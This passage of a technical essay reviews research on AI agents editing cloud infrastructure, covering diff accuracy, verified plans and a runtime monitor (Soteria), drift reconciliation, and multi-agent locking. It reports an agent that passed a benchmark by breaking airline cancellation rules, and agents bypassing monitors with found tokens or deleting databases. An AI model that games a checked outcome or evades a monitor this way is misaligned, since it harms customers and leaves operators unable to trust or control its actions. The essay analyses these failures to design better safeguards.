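2. It follows the field path from `spec` to `replicas`. In a list, it finds an entry by name and not by position, because positions shift when someone inserts a new entry.
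3. It asks the YAML parser where the value begins and ends. Here the 3 is character 121, counting from zero.
4. It copies everything before that character, writes the new value, and copies everything after it.

new text = old[0:121] + "5" + old[122:end]

The result differs from the original in one line:

```
-  replicas: 3  # never below 2
+  replicas: 5  # never below 2
```

The comment stays in the file because the program doesn't rewrite it. A more common method is to load the file into memory, change the value and write the whole file out again, which loses comments and can reorder entries.

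The edit is guaranteed to leave every other value v in the file unchanged (s′(v) = s(v) in the notation used earlier), so nobody has to list what should stay the same. But this guarantee covers only the text of the file, not the effects of applying it. Changing one word after `storage_encrypted` in a Terraform file would have destroyed a customer database.

The program makes no edit if it can't find the resource or the field, if the field holds a whole block instead of a single value, or if the file contains template code that the parser can't read. If two resources have the same kind and name, it chooses the one in the settings for a particular environment, a small exception to the rule against guessing, and otherwise lists the candidates and stops.

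In a small test with targets chosen to be difficult, the program never refused an edit it could have made, and it refused 88.9 percent of the edits it should have refused. It failed on *aliases*, which let one YAML entry reuse a value defined elsewhere in the file. The program overwrote the original definition and left the alias referring to nothing.

### When the model writes the text itself

Davineni compared the program with three procedures in which a model writes the text. The model either rewrote the whole file, wrote a *diff* (a list of lines to remove and add), or wrote a diff and got up to two more attempts if the diff didn't apply. Two models, the small Gemini 3.7 Flash and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, each did 83 tasks with five *seeds* (numbers that determine a model's random choices), or 415 runs per model for each procedure. A checker compared the data in the files and ignored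 their layout, so a reformatted file could still count as correct.

```
correct edits             Gemini 3.7 Flash    Claude Sonnet 5

whole file                      2.4%               97.6%
diff, strict matching           3.6%                1.2%
diff with two retries           9.2%               10.8%
program with the
correct intent                  100%                100%
```

When Gemini rewrote whole files, it got the same two of the 83 tasks right with every seed and never got the others right. About 80 of the tasks concern a single long file, so Gemini probably couldn't reproduce that file, and the result is little evidence of how it would do on shorter ones.

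Sonnet failed in only 10 of its 415 rewrites. The failures occurred in six tasks that it solved with other seeds, and in five of them it sometimes dropped the field it was supposed to change. An operator who had seen such an edit work once couldn't rely on the next attempt. Sonnet scored 2.4 percent in an early test, but only because Davineni had limited its output to 4,000 *tokens* (the word fragments that models write), and the long file needs about 9,300.

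The low scores for diffs are misleading too. Most diffs contained the right change with the wrong line numbers, which strict matching rejects. Davineni collected another 415 diffs from Sonnet and applied them with more tolerant methods:

```
                              applied    correct    wrong, but

no error

strict matching                 2.7%       2.7%        0%
find the old lines by
their content                  67.5%      67.5%        0%
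GNU patch, tolerant mode       96.4%      82.4%       14.0%
```

GNU patch is a standard program for applying diffs. In tolerant mode it accepts an approximate match, and about one in seven of its edits was wrong. A wrong edit can happen when two resources contain the same line. If the web service's line in the example file had no comment, a diff that replaces `replicas: 3` with `replicas: 5` and includes no other lines would also match the mail program's line. In the experiment, one diff that doubled a processor allowance was correct for one resource and wrong for a neighbour with identical lines.

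Finding the old lines by their content never put a change in the wrong place. Many coding agents similarly quote the old text and its replacement. Davineni mentions this method but didn't test it. If the quoted text occurs twice, the editing tool can return an error, and the model can then quote more of the surrounding lines. Such an agent would probably do much better than the diff scores suggest.

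The program's 100 percent result doesn't measure how well an agent would do, because Davineni supplied the correct intent for every task. The program copies the text on either side of a known position, which can hardly go wrong. If a model chose the right field and value 80 percent of the time, the program would produce a correct edit in 80 percent of cases, while rewriting the file with Sonnet's accuracy would produce a correct edit in about 78 percent. Jouini's Terraform test suggests that choosing the right change is the bigger problem.

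Davineni is an independent researcher testing his own tool, and he wants to repeat the experiment on at least 50 code collections before treating the variation between seeds as a general property of the model. The practical advantages are easier to accept. An intent takes 50 to 150 tokens however long the file is, and it always produces the same edit. His argument against diffs applies mainly to automation without review, but his own tool only proposes changes for a person to accept. A careful reviewer could also catch a misplaced diff, though not easily when two resources contain the same lines.

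### Requests instead of commands

The same approach can cover whole files. In *The Gatekeeper Knows Enough* (Abebayew, 2025), the agent gets a rough map of the system, such as the files of a software project, in a structured text format. To act, it attaches a request to an entry on the map, either `provide` to see the full content or `edit`, `write` or `delete` to make a change. A program checks the request, carries it out and returns an updated map. If the request is invalid, nothing changes.

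Abebayew contrasts this with an agent that types `rm -rf`. A `delete` request names its target, so a program can log or reject it more easily than a shell command. But the request still specifies an action rather than an end state. The protocol also doesn't define which deletions are valid, so an operator has to trust whoever writes that check. A `write` request allows even more, because the agent supplies the content, which could be any program.

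The experiment used three programming tasks: renaming a function across several files, building part of a website, and writing a program that collects data from a web page. Across seven models, agents using the protocol completed an average of 73 percent of the subtasks, compared with 58 percent for the best of four alternatives. They acted on a false belief about the system 0.8 times per run, compared with 3.1 times for the best alternative. That is a reduction by a factor of about four, not the order of magnitude that Abebayew reports.

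The protocol changes both what the agent sees and how it acts, and Abebayew didn't test the two separately. Since many of the avoided errors were false beliefs about the files, the map may have helped more than the restricted requests. The map also stays accurate only if nobody else changes the files between updates.

### Naming the next state and then checking it

*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write down in advance what each action should achieve, but doesn't restrict which actions it takes. The agent writes a chain of conditions in ordinary language, ending with the goal. It then acts to make the first condition true, and a language model compares the condition with what the agent observes afterwards. If the condition holds, the agent moves on to the next. If it doesn't, the agent tries another action, and after a set number of failures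 it rewrites the rest of the chain.

In a follow-up, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *World State Generator*, give the example of an agent that has to put an invoice through for payment:

```
first chain            result                     new chain

invoice located        holds                      (already done)

invoice approved
invoice submitted      refused, still a draft     invoice submitted
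for payment                                       for payment
```

The refusal reveals a rule that the agent didn't know, and the new chain takes it into account.

Such a chain can express changes that a single end state can't. For the renamed database column, the conditions could be that `telephone` exists, then that both columns agree in every row, then that `phone` is gone. But each check comes after the action, so an agent that drops `phone` too early will learn that the second condition has failed when the numbers are already lost. The conditions also don't protect anything they leave out. And unlike a Kubernetes controller, the process stops checking a condition once it has held, so a later action can undo it unnoticed.

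Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues tested the process on travel planning, web research, a simulated science laboratory and two sets of questions that require combining several documents. In the laboratory it scored 59.2 points with GPT-4, compared with 47.9 for the best earlier method using the same model. On travel planning it solved 61.7 percent of the tasks with a small model, while the best competitor solved 44.4 percent. The travel-planning comparison is less convincing because a program had already removed hotels and flights that broke the traveller's constraints.

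When the researchers replaced the check with one that always passes, the laboratory score fell to 15.7. This is a rough estimate, because they adjusted it with a factor calculated from the recorded runs, but it suggests that the check matters a great deal. The check is also the part that an operator has to trust most. In 79 percent of cases on one set of questions and 60 percent on the other, the checking model correctly judged whether the agent had reached the goal. For infrastructure, a program could often make this judgement instead, as with the two columns.

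The follow-up trained models to write better chains after a failure. The researchers built simulated environments whose rules a program enforces, recorded about 226,000 runs in them, and kept 238,563 rewritten chains in which at least one condition later held. Training two open models on these chains raised their scores on seven other benchmarks by 3.4 to 31.9 points. On a set of web tasks, one of the models, Gemma 4, just reworded the failed condition in 38 percent of its rewrites before training and 19 percent after.

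The training didn't cover the models that act and check. In 45 percent of the failed runs on two of the benchmarks, the acting model couldn't reach a correctly written condition. In another 20 percent, the checking model rejected a condition that already held. On a real system, a false rejection could lead an agent to repeat a change that had already worked, as the Railway customer did by repeatedly deleting the same volume.

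### Checking the steps before and during a run

None of these designs would reliably stop an agent that reaches the right state by breaking a rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to cancel two airline reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made that reservation eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so it gave the agent full marks.

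Soteria checks the steps. One of the airline's rules looks like this:

∀c ∈ Cancel: ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ id(c′) = id(c) ∧ result(c′) = true

A reservation may be cancelled only after a check has found that none of its flights have been flown.

The agent first writes a procedure in a small programming language. (He and colleagues call it a plan, but a Terraform plan comes from the engine.) Every tool has a *contract*, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Suppose the agent writes this procedure:

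```
look up the reservation
calculate the hours since booking
if 24 or fewer:  cancel
otherwise:       decline
```

Dafny, a program that checks proofs about code, rejects the procedure because the route to "cancel" doesn't include the check for flown flights. The agent gets the error message and up to eight retries. Dafny also checks that every call meets the tool's contract and that the procedure can't get stuck.

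A monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. This check is needed even with a verified procedure, because the agent may not follow the procedure and Dafny sometimes can't verify every rule. After a call is blocked, the agent can look at the procedure to see what to do next.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks and found no violations. As with Davineni's perfect score, the design largely guarantees this, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The share of tasks completed without a violation tells us more. These are the figures for Claude Opus 4.6:

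```
                                best other     Soteria
                                method

airline (50 tasks)                56.0%         88.0%
retail (114 tasks)                46.5%         90.4%
files and documents
(43 tasks)                        11.6%         18.6%
```

Opus completed 30.2 percent of the file tasks when nothing blocked its calls, but it broke a rule in more than half of those. One rule requires the agent to reread every file after writing it, so some violations may have been harmless.

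Most of the improvement seems to come from the monitor. On the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, verifying the procedures left the success rate at 32 percent. Building them from prepared parts raised it to 38 percent, and adding the monitor raised it to 62 percent. The advantage over other monitors may be smaller than it appears in the table. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec, which checks rules without a verified procedure, averaged 48.0 percent. The confidence intervals overlap, although AgentSpec let through an average of 4.4 violations per run.

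An operator has to trust the rules and the contracts, which a language model drafts and people correct. Drafting and correcting them took a few hours for each benchmark. The proof doesn't show that the procedure does what the customer asked for, and the verifier accepts only procedures without loops. Every call also has to pass through the monitor. It wouldn't have stopped the agent at PocketOS if that agent had sent its request directly to Railway with the token it found. With Opus, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from 32 to 80 cents.

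### How much an agent can still do

A narrow output can still cause a lot of damage. With a field-change intent, an agent can set `replicas` to 0 and switch off the web service, select a version of the program with a known security hole, or point the service to the wrong database. The program would make each of these edits perfectly. But an intent is easy to check, because a rule has to consider only a resource, a field and a value. A company could use a list like this:

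```
resource           field             permitted without review

Deployment web     spec.replicas     2 to 10
Deployment web     image version     tested releases
anything else                        nothing
```

The narrow format also prevents some useful changes. Davineni's program can't add a container or a setting that the file doesn't already have. The disk encryption repair described earlier required such an addition, because the original file contained nothing about encryption. More operations would help, but each one gives the agent another way to make a mistake. With an operation as general as Abebayew's `write`, the model is again producing whole files. A sensible compromise is to use intents for the changes they can express and make all other changes as ordinary edits with stricter review.

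How much work this would save depends on how many changes replace a single value. Davineni's experiment doesn't measure that, because he generated all 83 tasks from fields that his program can edit. A company could find out by counting such changes in the history of its configuration files.

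## Changes made outside the description, by people and by other agents

The history of a company's configuration files leaves out every change that someone made directly in the cloud. Suppose a web service runs out of memory at three in the morning. The engineer on call opens the cloud's web console, enlarges the machine from 2 to 8 GB, sees the service recover and goes back to bed. The Terraform description still asks for 2 GB. On Thursday, an agent adds a label to the machine so that the accounts department can find it:

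```
                    description     machine         service

Monday              2 GB            2 GB            runs
Tuesday, 3:00       2 GB            2 GB            out of memory
Tuesday, 3:20       2 GB            8 GB            runs
Thursday, apply     2 GB, label     2 GB, label     out of memory
```

The agent's edit is correct, and Terraform reaches the state that the description requires. But what the company wanted (W) changed on Tuesday, and nobody updated the description (D). A convergent engine therefore undoes the memory change that the operator wanted, whereas a shell command that only set the label would have left the memory alone.

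Terraform's plan would list the memory reduction next to the new label, so someone who reads the plan can stop it. In Amazon's engine, CloudFormation, the ordinary preview compares the new description with the last one and ignores the live machine. AWS (2025) added a preview that compares all three. Suppose the agent's task had been to raise the memory to 4 GB:

```
last description         2 GB
live machine             8 GB
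new description          4 GB

ordinary preview         2 GB becomes 4 GB
three-way preview        8 GB becomes 4 GB
```

The ordinary preview shows memory increasing from 2 GB to 4 GB, although the machine is about to drop from 8 GB to 4 GB. If a deployment that uses the new preview fails, CloudFormation restores the machine's actual 8 GB, not the 2 GB in the old description.

AWS documents two ways to repair drift: overwrite the live value, or update the description to match it. Choosing between them requires knowing why someone made the change, which none of the three versions records.

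Reddit went down for an hour and a half on 11 August 2016 because a package manager reversed a change that engineers had made by hand. According to BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, the engineers had switched off Reddit's autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers, while they upgraded ZooKeeper, the system from which it read which servers were healthy. The package manager detected the manual change and switched the autoscaler back on. The autoscaler then read half-migrated data and shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds. The Register (2016) reports that the package manager switched ZooKeeper back on instead, but BYU-SE's version fits the passage it quotes from Reddit's post.

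### Why engineers go around the description

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and found three typical situations:

- *Emergencies.* Engineers need the fix at once and use whatever tool is fastest.
- *Tuning.* Someone trying out ten settings would have to edit and deploy the description ten times, while a dashboard needs one click per attempt.
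- *Debugging.* Engineers switch on extra logging or set up a temporary dashboard, which infrastructure code supports poorly.

In each case, drift remains because nobody copies the result back into the description. The interviews give reasons but don't show how often each occurs.

Agents could remove much of the inconvenience of tuning by handling the repeated edits and deployments of a description. They help less in an emergency if a person still has to approve every plan. An agent with a shell and a password can also bypass the description and change the system directly, just as an engineer can.

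Copying outside changes back into the description by hand is slow. Terraform can't detect objects that someone created outside it, so an engineer has to search several cloud services for them. Some commercial tools repeatedly scan the whole cloud for these objects, but their constant requests can exceed the cloud's rate limits.

### From a log of calls to an edited description

Yang and colleagues built NSync, which starts from the cloud's own log. Every change ends up as a call to the cloud's programming interface, whether it came from Terraform, a script or a click in the console, and the cloud records it. NSync works backwards from these calls to the description. Suppose the engineer did a little more that Tuesday night:

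```
call in the log                  meaning                  kept?

DescribeInstances                look up machines         no, only reads
RunInstances                     create a test machine    no, deleted later
AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress    open the login port      yes
ModifyInstanceAttribute          enlarge the web          yes
                                 machine
TerminateInstances               delete the test machine  no, see above
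```

The procedure has four steps:

1. *Filter.* An ordinary program removes calls that only read, and failed attempts that someone repeated.
2. *Label.* A language model marks each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. The names alone can mislead: `CreateTags` updates an existing object, while `RunInstances` creates a new one.
3. *Consolidate.* Fixed rules reduce the calls for each object to their lasting effect. If someone attached a disk, detached it and attached it again, only one attachment remains.
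4. *Edit.* An agent changes the Terraform files, checks which differences are left, reviews its own edits and tries again if necessary.

The filter matters because the logs are long. In the experiments, the average log contained between 183 and 3,736 calls, depending on the project, and only eight to ten of them changed anything.

For the last step, the agent gets a report from NSync that lists the objects that differ and where they appear in the files. The agent does not get Terraform's plan, which would propose shrinking the machine again.

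Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most of the changes from Amazon's own instructions for routine operations. The comparison was with an agent that had the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same log, but only general tools for editing files and running commands:

```
                           general    NSync without    NSync
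                           agent      notes

right on one attempt       0.49       0.76             0.80
right at least once
in three attempts          0.71       0.95             0.97
```

The notes are a file in which NSync records what it has learned about a project. They help on average, but in one of the five projects the single-attempt score was 0.70 without them and 0.65 with them.

The single-attempt figure is more useful to an operator. The researchers counted a success in three attempts by comparing each result with a correct answer, but a company with real drift has no such answer to help it choose the best attempt. The test may also have been easier than real cases. The researchers caused the drift by deploying an altered Terraform description from a separate folder, so Terraform could express every change, and the logs didn't contain the unnecessary steps a tired engineer might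 take.

NSync's accuracy comes mostly from the report of remaining differences. Without it, success within three attempts on one project fell from 0.98 to 0.60. Skipping the labelling and consolidation left that figure at 0.98 but made the runs more expensive. The general agent, which relied on Terraform's plans, sometimes concluded that it should apply the old description, which would have undone the change it had to record. An agent doing this job should therefore not have permission to apply anything.

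### A description that agrees with whatever happened

NSync treats every change as one to keep. In the example, it would correctly write the larger machine into the description, but it would also write in the open login port, which the engineer had forgotten to close. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some drift should be reversed, and leave the problem of identifying it to future work. The log isn't enough to distinguish the two changes here, because the same engineer made both calls within the same twenty minutes.

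There is a more general problem. Let D(s) be the description that a program infers from the current state s. If the program works properly, then

s ∈ D(s) for every state s.

When NSync updates the description to match the infrastructure, every state passes the check, so passing doesn't show whether the change was right. Suppose an agent deletes the customer database with a direct call. NSync finds the deletion in the log and removes the database from the description. Terraform then compares the description with the infrastructure and reports that nothing needs changing, which would be a perfect result by the experiment's standard.

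A description can serve as a check on an agent's actions only if someone decided on its content independently of those actions. The old description still meets this condition, so the review should cover the difference between it and NSync's proposal. In the database case, that difference is a deleted entry, which a person would notice and which the rules for Terraform plans could be adapted to reject. The same is true of a login port open to the whole internet. But this works only if the proposal waits for approval. If a company accepts every proposal automatically, the description accurately records what its agents have done but can no longer be used to check their actions.

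Such a list is still useful. The cloud provider, not the agent, writes the log, so it is better evidence than an explanation a language model gives afterwards, such as the one the agent at PocketOS gave. The log also shows which account made a change and when, so whoever decides whether to keep or reverse the change can start by asking the account's owner.

### When the monitoring is wrong

Comparing a description with a system also requires accurate information about the system. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a machine is reachable, using a stored list of network addresses. After a network fault, the router gives machine 1's address to another device. The tool then contacts that device, gets an answer and reports that machine 1 is healthy, with nothing in the output to suggest an error.

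RIVA divides the work between two agents. One picks a property from the description and judges the evidence, and the other devises and runs the checks. The first agent may reach a conclusion only after K different checks of the same property. For example, the second agent could read a program's log through the monitoring tool and then open the log file on the machine.

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested this on AIOpsLab, a collection of tasks in which agents look for faults in running services. They made one monitoring tool at a time return empty text instead of data. These are the shares of tasks solved, in percent:

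```
                       all tools    log tool    metrics tool
                       work         empty       empty

single agent           28.0         25.9        28.6
RIVA, one check        27.7         24.8        29.0
RIVA, two checks       43.8         46.7        53.3
RIVA, three checks      0            0           0
```

Averaged over the two faulty tools, the single agent scored 27.3 percent and RIVA with two checks scored 50.0 percent. But the single agent did almost as well with a broken tool as with working ones, so there was little loss to make up. On some tasks it did better with a broken tool, because an empty log distracted it less than a long one.

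With working tools, RIVA's gain seems to come from the second check, because in Abuzakuk and colleagues' own results, RIVA with one check has the same two agents and scores no better than one agent alone. They attribute most of the gain to the division of labour instead. With three checks, RIVA solved nothing, because AIOpsLab doesn't offer three different ways to check the same thing and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

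The tasks involve finding faults rather than comparing a system with a Terraform file, so the percentages are little guide to how much drift RIVA would find. Empty text is also the easiest kind of false output to recognise. The method relies on different checks failing independently, but two tools that read the same outdated copy of the data would agree on a wrong answer.

If an agent asks how many machines are running and gets an empty answer, it should check another way before concluding that there are none. The check takes little effort, and without it the agent may try to correct the apparent drift by creating a second set of machines, as Terraform did at DataTalks.Club when the state file was missing.

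### Two agents and one machine

Drift can also come from another agent that is doing its job. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, agent A has to delete a machine for good, while agent B has to replace it with a new one. Neither knows about the other. What happens depends on whose request arrives first:

```
        B deletes first             A deletes first

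1       B deletes the machine       A deletes the machine
2       A's deletion fails          B's deletion fails
3       B creates a new machine     B finds no machine and
                                    creates a new one
4       A retries and deletes it    -

end     no machine                  a new machine
```

The agent that deletes first is the one that fails to achieve its goal. Neither agent made a mistake. Each had a correct description of what its own user wanted, but no state satisfies both descriptions, so the timing of the requests determines which goal is met. The error message shows that the deletion failed, but not that someone else has other plans for the machine.

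Two descriptions can conflict even when they ask for different objects:

```
A wants             B wants              the problem

6 more network      6 more network       only 10 are left
addresses           addresses

subnet "blue" in    subnet "green" in    Azure makes one change
a shared network    the same network     to a network at a time
```

The network could provide six addresses to either agent but not twelve to both, and neither description shows what the other requires. The two subnets are compatible in the end state, and the conflict arises only while the agents are making their changes.

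Such collisions can happen without language models, and even when all the plans come from one author. In October 2025, Amazon's database service DynamoDB had an outage that began with two programs applying plans from the same planner. According to AWS, one program was unusually slow and was still applying an old plan when the other finished applying a newer one and started a clean-up of outdated plans. The clean-up deleted the old plan while the slow program was applying it.

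Li and colleagues propose CloudWeaver, a layer between agents and the cloud that keeps a map of all resources and their dependencies. In each session, one agent works on one task and sees only the session's own resources and those that other sessions have explicitly shared with it, so unrelated changes don't confuse it. When an agent sends a call, CloudWeaver determines what the call would affect, checks it against the session's view and then against the full map, and forwards it only if it doesn't conflict with anything in progress.

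CloudWeaver uses two mechanisms for this. The first is locks that cover different amounts of infrastructure. An agent that creates a machine gets an exclusive lock on it, and CloudWeaver marks the subnet, network and region that contain it as in use. A second agent can still create another machine in the same subnet, because more than one agent can mark a subnet as in use. It can't delete the subnet, because deletion needs an exclusive lock, which isn't available while the subnet is in use.

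The second mechanism reserves capacity before the cloud receives the call. If A reserves six of the ten addresses, four remain, and CloudWeaver rejects B's request for six. If A's call fails, the addresses become available again.

A rejected agent learns which resource caused the conflict and what the other agent is trying to do with it. In the first example, B could then stop and ask its user whether the company still needs the machine. CloudWeaver doesn't judge which goal is right, and its locks wouldn't fully prevent the problem. Each lock covers a single call, but B's replacement takes two, so A's deletion could still come between or after them. B would have to read the history that CloudWeaver keeps for each resource and interpret it correctly.

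The first test was small, with six Azure calls from three sessions, two of which added subnets to the same network:

```
                          time        calls completed

one call at a time        33.03 s     6 of 6
all at once               18.33 s     5 of 6
CloudWeaver               25.55 s     6 of 6
```

CloudWeaver took 22.6 percent less time than running the calls one by one, because it delayed only the second subnet. A fairer comparison would have been to run all the calls at once and retry the rejected one after a few seconds, but Li and colleagues didn't time that. The calls were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how an agent would respond to a conflict report. The researchers also used TLA+ to check the locking procedure and prove that sessions can't block each other forever.

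Requiring both agents to edit one shared Terraform description would be simpler and would prevent some of these conflicts, because contradictory edits would appear in the same entry before anything changed on the machine. Terraform would also lock the state file during a run. Li and colleagues object that a single lock delays unrelated work, and that dividing the infrastructure into separate projects doesn't help when two projects share a network or a quota. Both objections are fair, but a small company with two agents can probably tolerate the delay.

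Li and colleagues also criticise NSync for acting only after the description and the cloud have diverged. NSync does work this way, but CloudWeaver doesn't remove the need for it. If CloudWeaver allows a direct call that enlarges a machine, the Terraform file is as outdated as it would be without CloudWeaver.

### Whether to keep a description at all

In Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), Arnaud Lheureux and David Wright defend maintaining a description for now, though a company might question the need for one if people and agents keep changing systems directly. They call infrastructure code the "canonical ledger" against which agents and people check a platform, and say that audits and undoing changes require a record that people can read and review.

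They predict that the authoritative documents will instead be policies, architecture diagrams and records of past decisions, together with a complete trace of what each agent did. Infrastructure code would be one of several formats that an agent generates as needed.

In this future, policies and traces would not record which resources should exist now. A company that has lost all its databases still satisfies the policy "all databases must be encrypted". A trace can show that an agent deleted a database on Tuesday, but not that there should be one today. If somebody writes that down, the company has a desired-state description again, even if it is called something else. An architecture diagram could include the database, but a diagram detailed enough to rebuild the system from would be just as much work to keep up to date as a description. Two agents could also read the same diagram differently,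 while an engine interprets a description by fixed rules.

Crossplane's makers recommend that agents submit descriptions to a single interface and let Kubernetes-style controllers carry out the changes. They argue that an agent that has to coordinate the steps itself becomes a "fragile orchestrator". The proofs for Kubernetes controllers partly support this argument, because a controller can resume after a crash and an agent's script often can't.

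But a controller's constant correction makes the night-time emergency worse. Terraform left the larger machine alone until Thursday, whereas a controller might shrink it again almost immediately. To keep the fix, engineers have to put it in the description or pause the controller, and they need to know how before an emergency happens. This rule is reasonable if the description takes a minute to change, but dangerous if every change has to wait for a reviewer who is asleep.

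Webframp's *You Were Never Declaring State. You Were Observing by Hand* takes the opposite view. In this account, engineers inspected the infrastructure, decided what it should be and wrote that down in a Terraform file because the tool couldn't inspect the infrastructure itself. Agents can, so they can record everything that exists in a cloud account, save each survey as a new version and find drift by comparing versions, without a description of the desired state.

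Terraform refreshes its records before it plans, and a Kubernetes controller spends most of its time observing, so "blind" is an exaggeration. But a survey does have an advantage with objects that are not in Terraform's records, such as the `test` machine that never appeared in the plan.

Comparing two surveys shows what changed but not which version was right. If Monday's survey contains a customer database and Tuesday's doesn't, either somebody retired it or an agent deleted it by mistake. A survey is a description inferred from the current state and has the same weakness as NSync's. A faulty monitoring tool can also corrupt it.

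Webframp concedes that new resources, compliance rules and choosing which version to return to still require someone to state what they want. That statement would move into the agent's workflows and data definitions. Webframp considers creating new resources a small part of the work, but gives no figures. Its list of cases also omits the most ordinary one, an existing database that should continue to exist.

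All three sources promote products, and none offers measurements. The Microsoft post recommends Copilot, Azure and Defender, although both engineers call the views their own. Crossplane's makers are promoting Crossplane. Webframp's post presents Swamp, a tool for agents, and an extension for it published under the name webframp. A user called nickstinemates submitted the post to Hacker News, and Nick Stinemates is one of Swamp's founders, according to the company's podcast, Infrastructure Frontiers. The submission shows that the company liked the argument, but doesn't show that it paid for the post.

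Swamp's makers have already tried once to replace infrastructure code. They spent six years on System Initiative, which represented infrastructure as an editable graph instead of files, and according to the website Infrastructure as Code, "Nobody wanted it." The site's author, who received an early build of Swamp, thinks it failed because it was one more tool for specialists and developers still had to wait for those specialists to make changes, not because it used a graph. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that companies want to keep their files.

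A company could get most of the benefit by describing only the objects whose loss or exposure would hurt it, such as databases, backups, access rights and firewall openings, and requiring approval for every change to that list. Agents could survey the rest and report what they find. The company would then get an alarm if a customer database went missing, but only a line in a report if a test machine did.
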